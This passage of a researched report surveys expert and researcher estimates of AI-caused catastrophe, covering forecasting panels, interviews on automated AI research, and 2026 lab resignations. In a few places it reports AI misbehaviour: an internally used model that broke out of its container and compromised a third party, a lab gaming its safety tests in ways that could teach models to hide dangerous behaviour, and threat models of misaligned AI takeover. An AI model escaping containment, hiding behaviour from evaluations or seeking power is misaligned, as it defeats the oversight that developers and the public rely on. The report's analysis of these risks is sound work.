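The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, then polled them after giving them memos by some of the most influential people in that circle. Several of the memos promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the critic took that topic's popularity in the poll as a sign that the memos had swayed participants. The critic estimated that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

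The organisers accepted that they had selected people with a particular outlook, which they thought was reasonable for an event about existential risk, but they disagreed with the criticism of the memos. They had highlighted some memos at the start but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of obedient AI received many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted received fewer. The organisers also thought many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this.

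This reply is fairly convincing about the reading list but less so about the invitations. If people who share an outlook vote for memos, the winning memos will reflect that outlook. Another commenter argued that a good test would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each school of thought, including machine learning academics and people who want to stop AI development. The commenter guessed that the Summit would get a middling score. An attendee thought that about two and a half of five such groups were decently represented.

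Who attended probably affected the two results differently. People who doubt that AI could end civilisation rarely go to a summit on existential security, so the 25% is almost certainly higher than it would be among AI experts in general. But if the guest list had only favoured people afraid of misaligned AI, attendees should have wanted more work on it, and on average they wanted slightly less. The Summit is therefore better evidence of how priorities are changing among people who already take extinction seriously than of how likely extinction is.

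### Two surveys from 2021

In May 2021, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including some at OpenAI, DeepMind, universities and a large charitable funder. Forty-four replied, and the organiser broke down some of the answers by employer.

The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. The second was how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. Some people gave a higher answer to the second because they thought researchers might solve the technical problem and a company might then ignore the solution. One respondent worried that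 making AI safe would always make it less capable, and that competition would "lead to doom".

On the second question, the mean among MIRI staff was 80%. The mean was about 21% among people who named OpenAI as their employer, compared with 28% among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. Both groups had a median of 26%. This gives little sign that working for a lab made people less worried, but the groups were tiny, and OpenAI was under much less commercial pressure in 2021 than after ChatGPT's release. Even a large difference could have reflected who chooses to work at each place.

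The organiser, who knew the field well, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did.

Another team surveyed 75 people from overlapping organisations at about the same time. They asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in any way, including through misuse. The median answer was only 10%, although a broader question should produce a higher one. About 2% of those who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 19% in the first survey. The second team also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

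### What a broader panel forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, runs a less selective panel. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Panel members answer new questions in regular rounds.

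In its round from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths at the current population, hundreds of times the threshold in the Delphi study. The institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe if progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. Slow progress would leave AI as a capable assistant, while rapid progress would produce systems that match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' estimates with no assumption about progress.

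| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

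Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would shock governments into imposing protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Many of them think such a reaction is plausible, since both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so widespread that it would play a part in almost any future pandemic or war, while others saw those as large dangers that would exist without it.

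Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts to smaller AI disasters. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050 at 70%, while experts put it at 62% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This order may not hold for the largest catastrophes, because a software error could easily cost $100 billion but is unlikely to kill 800 million people.

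The panel also considered an outcome close to power concentration, in which two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert gave this a roughly 25% chance if AI progress is rapid. Experts with higher forecasts argued that AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier. This outcome is less severe than the permanent takeover that concerned people at the Summit, because a country that becomes authoritarian can later recover. Still, experts thought it far more likely than a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

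For its study of misuse, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but testing suggested that one had already done so by April 2025.

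The institute has since begun collecting forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The best models now predict events about as well as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but they were also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their agreement with worried humans isn't independent evidence.

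### Why superforecasters and specialists disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October they made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert finished with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

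Selection effects may explain some of this gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is much more common in that movement than elsewhere. Few experts would spend months on a forecasting tournament, and those who did may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

The institute later studied the disagreement with a smaller group of 22 people. The "concerned" camp, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two camps read each other's arguments and looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but neither camp changed its view much. Learning the answer to the best question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

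The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two sides began with different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly, so a prediction of humanity's sudden end would need extraordinary evidence. The concerned gave more weight to what has happened to less capable species when a more capable one arrived. Events of the next few years can't easily settle this disagreement. The camps were much closer on the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned at 40%, which suggests that many sceptics mainly doubted that the danger would arrive soon, rather than that it existed.

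Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has tested them over 75 years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

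The 2026 panel has shown the same tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in which both groups predicted how long a software task the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were about three and a half hours, and a new model reached three hours and six minutes before the round closed. Most experts on the panel expected AGI this century, with a median date of 2050 if it came. That is 17 years later than the Summit's date, although the panel's definition excluded physical work and should in that respect have been easier to meet.

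Underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the danger, since a person can expect very capable AI and also expect people to control it. Judging roughly from the panel's scenarios, if experts accepted that progress would be rapid, their median chance of catastrophe by 2100 would double from 5% to 10%. That would bring them closer to the Summit's 25%, but timelines can't explain the remaining difference.

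### How one danger can produce both 0.0001% and 25%

Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI results with the institute, gives medians for several outcomes and dates, which makes it possible to compare forecasts that differ in only one respect. Each of the first three changes in the table affects only the deadline, the threshold or the people answering. The last row, from the Summit, changes several things at once.

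| What changes | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% |
| Later deadline | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Lower threshold | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Different people | AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
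| Different people, broader outcome, any cause | Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The 2022 superforecasters' estimate was 3,800 times higher by 2100 than by 2030, although the period was only about ten times longer, so they evidently thought that almost all the danger lay after 2030. The experts on the 2026 panel gave estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. Both work out at a little under 0.07% a year, so on average the experts expected the next few years to be about as dangerous as later ones.

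The superforecasters' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity was between five and six times their 0.38% estimate for extinction. The AI experts' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity was 12%, again between five and six times the superforecasters' estimate for that outcome. The experts' 12% is about 30 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two figures are for different outcomes.

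The Summit's higher figure could reflect its guest list, the inclusion of disempowerment, the inclusion of causes other than AI, or AI progress since 2022. No survey separates all of these, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much the guest list can matter. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, using a question adapted from the large 2023 survey of AI authors. The median answer for the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in the 2023 survey, and 40–60% among the audience before the event began. The paper says self-selection was probably one reason for the difference, but the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later.

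Wording can have an even larger effect on people who rarely think about small probabilities. In research for the 2022 tournament, the general public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers phrased the question differently. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but the two surveys from 2021 suggest that wording affects them too.

The estimate depends on which average is used. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have the same median and mean. The median is the answer of the middle person, who thinks disaster is unlikely, while most of the mean comes from the one person who thinks it is likely.

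## Interviews with researchers inside and outside the labs

Interviewers have asked researchers why AI worries them and why they keep working on it. Surveys rarely ask the first question and almost never ask the second. In one study, 20 of 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab staff who spoke privately to a journalist gave several reasons for building what they fear, including the hope of enormous benefits and the belief that a competitor would build it anyway.

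### What 25 researchers said about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs, and four others had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

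The team found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It also asked interviewees to suggest people who might hold different views. But 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and those with no interest in the subject had little reason to spend an hour on an interview.

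The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with models that could do it, what might reduce the risks, and how those risks compared with others from AI. They also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did, until people are no longer needed.

Most of those who feared automated research worried about its general effects rather than one particular disaster. In 18 interviews, people said it would make every other danger worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," said a researcher at a nonprofit. In 17, they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Somebody whose main fear is misuse or misalignment could give either answer, so this doesn't show that these researchers fear those dangers any less.

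The order of the questions may also have raised the figure of 20. The interviewers asked people to compare automated research with other risks only after nine questions about automated research. Field alone then identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude to classify each person's position. They didn't measure how often another reader would have agreed. Someone who said "I'm quite worried, but more so about bioweapons" could have been counted in the 20 or left out.

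The abstract lists power concentration among the interviewees' most common concerns, but it came up in only six interviews, the same number as job losses. A former lab researcher feared that the first organisation to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Only three interviewees named commercial pressure to use systems that automate research quickly as a risk, although interviewees mentioned competition much more often when predicting what companies would do. Like the Delphi panel, they may have preferred naming harms to naming their causes.

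Sixteen people expressed doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A person can doubt explosive growth and still be afraid, because a government that needs two years to write a regulation would struggle to keep up even if AI only tripled the speed of research.

### Why lab staff and academics disagreed

Researchers at frontier labs mostly thought that steady improvements to existing methods would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often thought it would take fundamental breakthroughs. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear view expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

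Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. These views date from 2025, when one interviewee said that an AI system training a model by itself would be a meaningful sign of progress. By August 2026, Field could point to an agent built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again.

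Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Some said that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab, and that once there they watch it improve faster than outsiders expect. One former lab researcher recalled hearing repeated arguments that progress would stop, all of which had proved false. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate.

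Academics also face pressures. One PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought that academics might lose funding over it. Academics may therefore be biased too, though probably in different ways from lab researchers.

In these interviews, lab employees took automated research more seriously than academics did, and one said that company leaders encouraged staff to think about the risks. This is weak evidence against the common suspicion that lab employees play down danger to protect their employer, because a lab that might soon automate its own research is also an attractive investment. Commercial pressure could lead lab staff to focus more on this danger and less on those that are less flattering to the company, such as poor security. The sample also included only seven current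 lab researchers, so one person changing their mind would move the group's result by 14 percentage points.

### What companies might keep for internal use

Twenty interviewees clearly predicted what labs would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six expected something in between, such as companies making different choices. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. That figure may be higher because it includes people who expected a mixture.

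| Reason given | Interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the models internal** | |
| Protecting a lead over competitors | 12 |
| Saving scarce computing power for the lab's own research | 10 |
| Preventing others from copying or misusing the technology | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture | 6 |
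| Valuable uses that only outside customers would find | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

Interviewees disagreed about whether labs would do better to keep their computing power for their own use or sell it to customers. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If customers would pay only $200,000 for the same computing, the lab would do better to keep it. A startup founder disagreed, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. One PhD student said a lab could do both by keeping its best model and using it to train cheaper ones for sale.

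Commercial pressure can make a company rush a product out, but if these interviewees are right, it could also lead a company to hold a model back while still racing to develop the next one. Outsiders might mistake this for caution. They would also have less chance to test the model or learn what it could do, which is why one nonprofit researcher called internal-only use "a big risk factor". A model can also do harm without being released to customers. Field cites an incident from July 2026, when a model that OpenAI used only internally broke out of its container and compromised a third party.

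### Limits or transparency

The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a company crosses them. A nonprofit forecaster said that the more precise a limit is, the less closely it is connected to the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a government could forbid any model that scores above 80% on a set of research tasks. Inspectors could easily check the score, but a model that scores 79% might already be transforming AI research, while one that scores 85% might be good only at tests.

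Others worried about enforcement and timing. A lab researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former lab researcher said that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. Another former lab researcher called crude rules "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. They suggested making companies report how far they had automated their research and giving outsiders more information about models used internally. The abstract says almost all participants favoured such measures, and Field later wrote that they all agreed more visibility was needed. But the results give a count only for a narrower claim, that five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. A reporting rule would restrict labs much less than a ban, so lab employees' preference for it could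 reflect their employers' interests. But a researcher at a nonprofit also preferred mandatory reporting.

Field's own recommendations go further and include public hearings at which chief executives and senior researchers testify under oath, and regular anonymous interviews with lab researchers by a US government body. These interviews could provide the kind of evidence Field and colleagues collected, but from more people and over a longer period.

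### What safety experts said in 2023 and 2024

In an older set of interviews, safety specialists already disagreed about the main danger. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 of them whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research, published the results in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024).

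Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common answer. Seven people accepted this story at least partly, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean didn't discuss every topic with every person, so the other eight didn't necessarily disagree with it. The group leaned towards concern because everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. But nobody from MIRI was available, so some of the field's most pessimistic researchers were missing.

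Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, was one of the two who rejected the story. In older arguments, AI was like a genie that follows the words of a request and ignores what the person wants. Turner pointed out that language models usually understand a short request without a long list of conditions. He still thought AI could take over, but only if a person told it to, for instance if North Korea asked a very capable system to kill everyone in the United States. The danger would then be misuse rather than misalignment. Someone who believes in misalignment could answer that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it.

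Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. She argued that people can currently earn a living because others need their labour, and that AI could remove that protection. She therefore supported open-source AI, so that ordinary people could have their own systems, and thought the added risk of terrorism was worth accepting. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat, a fear that could lead someone who also cares about safety to support the opposite policy.

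Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, worried that AI systems in banks, courts and other institutions would fail to follow social and legal rules. Even if no AI sought power, people might then stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy could collapse.

Some interviewees were also concerned about AI that can do AI research. Four thought it would probably lead to very rapid progress, and one thought this unlikely. David Krueger, who later co-wrote the study of 25 researchers, was among those who called this ability a critical threshold.

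Unlike the 25 researchers, many of McLean's interviewees spoke under their own names, so readers can compare their answers with their other work and check where they worked. Named interviewees can still have conflicts of interest. Adam Gleave, for example, ran FAR AI and commented on drafts of the report.

### Why researchers build what they fear

Jasmine Sun, a journalist covering Silicon Valley's AI industry, has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends. She spoke to more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for a *New York Times* essay published in April 2026, according to her *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026). The essay, excerpted in *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse [We aren't ready]* (2026), described a growing fear that ordinary people would lose their economic power as AI took their jobs,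 whereas people in Silicon Valley had previously talked more about rogue AI.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sun said she had asked lab researchers what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future, and almost all of them had no idea. Some researchers also thought there was roughly a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, which Sun called "not an uncommon belief" at the labs. She then asked why they were building it.

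The most common answer, Sun thought, was that the benefits would justify the risks. These researchers hoped that AI would cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from unpleasant work. Others thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. An Anthropic employee might fear the technology but expect OpenAI, Google and xAI to continue if Anthropic stopped. Sun summarised this attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Some added that they could make the technology safer by taking part.

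Another reason was money, since researchers who expected AI to destroy the value of ordinary work wanted to own part of a company that would profit from it. This fear therefore helps labs recruit. Sun said that a friend studying for a PhD at Berkeley had seen about half of her year group decide to finish early and join AI labs, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to improve their chances of being hired. This is a second-hand account of one group, but it suggests that commercial pressure can influence what academics study before any company employs them.

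Sun also met a few influential people who did not mind whether humans stayed in control, or who preferred that AI take over. One of them worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Sun stressed that this view was uncommon at the labs. Someone who holds it would not regard loss of control as a catastrophe, however likely it was.

Qureshi (2026) listed similar motives when summarising the interview in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Qureshi had asked Sun whether such talk was just posturing, and she accepted that some of it was. She said most people who joke about a "permanent underclass" don't literally expect one, but she took the idea seriously because she knew people who had changed careers partly over it.

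Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has publicly defended a similar choice. He told Wiblin in October 2025 that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, though he still gave roughly even odds of a good outcome. He believes Anthropic can compete while putting safety first, but he rejects the idea that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. If he is right, the rest would not be persuaded to follow if one lab stopped.

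Five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Three interviewees thought the safety community was too close to the labs, partly because employees may want their own company to reach AGI first. Jamie Bernardi gave OpenAI some credit because ChatGPT had made governments pay attention.

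Interviews cannot easily separate a person's reasons from their excuses. One researcher might join a lab because she thinks she can make its models safer, while another joins for the salary and adopts the same argument a year later. Both will give the same reason for working there, and both may believe it. Their actions would be better evidence, such as whether they would move to a safety team for less pay or leave if managers ignored their advice. Sun's conversations were off the record and she gave no counts, so readers can't tell how common each reason was. Even if every researcher were rationalising, the arguments for working at a lab could still be correct.

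### What lab employees told a government-commissioned team

Lab staff had described similar worries two years earlier. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) published *Defense in Depth*, a report the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. They blamed competition for pushing labs to invest in more capable AI "at the expense of safety and security", and warned of stolen models and loss of control.

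They had spoken to more than 200 people over 13 months. These included government officials, security experts and staff from cloud computing companies, so the total gives little idea of how many lab employees shared the concerns. The report carried a notice that its views were not those of the US government. The interviewers wanted a new agency with the power to license AI development, which gave them a reason to select alarming testimony.

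*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes several concerns about safety at AI labs. One employee worried that an unnamed lab was neglecting safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected AGI soon but lacked adequate measures to contain it. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer can do this by training a model on test questions known in advance, which may only teach the model to hide dangerous behaviour.

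Nobody outside the project can check these accounts because the authors did not name the employees or their companies. The wording is also uncertain. The phrase "lax approach to safety", which attracted attention, was the authors' description of what the first employee had said. Some of the claims could have come from someone with a grudge or someone who saw only part of the company's work.

According to co-author Jeremie Harris, many of the anonymous employees thought they would probably lose their ability to influence later decisions if they went public. People who stay at a lab to make it safer therefore have a reason to keep quiet about its failures, even if their employer never threatens them.

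## Resignations, open letters and warnings from serving staff

In the autumn of 2026, lab researchers began to say publicly what others had told interviewers in private. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Several serving employees agreed with him under their own names. One of them, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Other researchers who left labs that year had different concerns, including advertising and hurried product launches.

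### What Jacob Coxon alleged

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026). On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, saying he had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years.

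He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought Anthropic's staff kept going because they expected any company that overtook them to be less responsible. Lab employees had given the journalist Jasmine Sun much the same reason off the record.

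Coxon put recursive self-improvement first among the risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* quotes his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He told CNN that he feared today's models less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In his account, automated research could lead to loss of control and the death of everyone.

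His most widely quoted claim was that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing other people's beliefs, and he gave no probability. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree that AI "could" kill everyone.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought neither company's safety work could withstand the competitive pressure on it. He did not say the work was fake. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pushing ahead.

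A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon gave little detail about what should be done, but he wrote that a solution might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a decision this large should not come from "a private company's Slack".

Critics questioned how much he could know about Anthropic. He told Mills that he had been there for four months. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who put his stay at six weeks. By any of these counts, most of his three years were at OpenAI. Sceptics also noted that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. This shows that he planned the publicity, but has little bearing on whether he was right.

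### What his colleagues and other researchers said

paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September, 28 times as many as a similar resignation had received in 2024. In paddo's view, it spread because people who still worked at the labs confirmed it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, gave more weight to timing and to how easily fear spreads, since the public was already more concerned about AI than it had been during earlier resignations.

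Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly heading towards one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reproduced the posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

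Later in the month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in one of several videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He called his figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In 2016 he had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction.

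| Person | Position | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Independent scientist | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10% is "reasonable" |
| Paul Christiano | Former US official | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful", no number |
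| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Next few years | "Could happen", no number |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Literal extinction | None given | Did not know |

The three 10% figures mean different things. Hubinger gave a minimum and a deadline, Nanda gave a minimum with no deadline, and Hinton endorsed a round number. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. All three are personal judgements given without a calculation.

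Hubinger's estimate is still far higher than the typical expert's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least five times that, and it covers a worse outcome over less than half the time.

Christiano described a different event from the others, an irreversible loss of control. People could survive that, at least for a while, so his statement is not an estimate of extinction. His timing also fits poorly with VandeHei and Allen's summary that nobody was warning of an imminent threat and that researchers mainly feared what would follow once AI could improve itself.

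Some of Coxon's supporters probably had other routes to catastrophe in mind. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that Coxon was right about what researchers believe, but he had said in his earlier interview with McLean that he thought AI would take over only if a person told it to. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity.

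Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacked a plan may be more informative than his probability, because he leads the team that would help write one and should know whether it exists. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, wrote that there was no "viable scientific plan" for the risks from self-improving AI. Marks wrote that researchers only had ways to "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

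In a more reassuring official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Amodei, who had just published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

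### People who left for other reasons

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter that said "The world is in peril". He said the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", which he called a "poly-crisis" in a footnote citing a book on the subject. Sharma clearly thought humanity faced a serious danger, but his letter is poor evidence for ranking misuse above misalignment or the reverse.

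Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week and explained why in *The New York Times*. According to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), she objected to OpenAI's advertising plans. Selling adverts gives a company a reason to make its chatbot keep people talking and influence what they buy. This is a direct complaint about commercial pressure, but the harm need not involve weapons, rogue AI or deaths. News reports still grouped the two departures together, as in Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026), whose headline said top researchers were quitting and "warning of risks".

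David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear power plant.

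Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). If a company finds one serious flaw after each launch, that flaw might embarrass some customers when the product writes emails, but could shut down a hospital when the product can break into computer systems.

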